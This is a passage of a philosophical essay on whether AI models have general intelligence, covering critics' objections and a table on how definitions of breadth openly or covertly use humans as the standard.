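Kenny Easwaran objects that the essay simply assumes humans have general intelligence. The essay states this assumption openly, and sets aside the view that nobody has general intelligence as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The assumption is harmless if the claim is only that AI models are as general as people, but it would be a serious gap in an argument that either is general by a standard that doesn't mention humans.

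Tim Maudlin's complaint is about intelligence more than breadth. He says a large enough table of questions and answers could match a person's replies on every subject without being intelligent. In his view, when we judge other people by their behaviour, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the essay changes the meaning of AGI. The term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they think that good results on many benchmarks don't establish this. Some of their evidence, about what models couldn't do at the beginning of 2026, has dated quickly. Their conceptual point still holds, because a mind can do well on a long list of familiar tasks and still fail at a new one. But somebody has to choose the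 new tasks, and people tend to think of ones that another person could do.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the essay, criticizes the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This fits the facts better than a plain yes or no. Language models and people can each do many things the other can't, and whether AI has human-level intelligence depends on how we weigh those abilities.

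### Open and hidden human standards

Some definitions of breadth explicitly use humans as the standard, while others use a human standard without stating it. Similarly, a tailor who says that a jacket fits Tom has made a claim that anyone can check. If he has tried it only on Tom and says that it is the right size, he may be relying on the same measurements, but he hasn't said whose they are.

We can check a definition of breadth for a hidden human standard by imagining that humans had evolved with sonar and poor eyesight, and asking whether the definition would still pick out the same tasks.

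| Standard | Does it mention humans? | Would the tasks change? |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| Tasks outside the human range that have "utility" (Goldfeder and colleagues) | only to exclude what humans can already do | yes |
| All computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | no | no, though people might choose another reference machine |
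| Doing everything another mind can do, and more | no | no |

Human-centric bias is a weak objection to a standard like Hendrycks and colleagues', because they don't present it as neutral. Critics can still object that the comparison is too narrow for some purpose, or that the tests are poor. The charge is a stronger objection to using words like "utility", "important" and "valuable" without specifying for whom, because readers may take the result for a fact about minds in general. Goldfeder and colleagues could fix their definition by adding "to humans" after "utility".

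A standard openly based on humans can also become a hidden one when people shorten its wording. Hendrycks and colleagues' test can show that a machine matches a well-educated adult. But they also call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and their test can't support that claim any more than a list of human jobs could.
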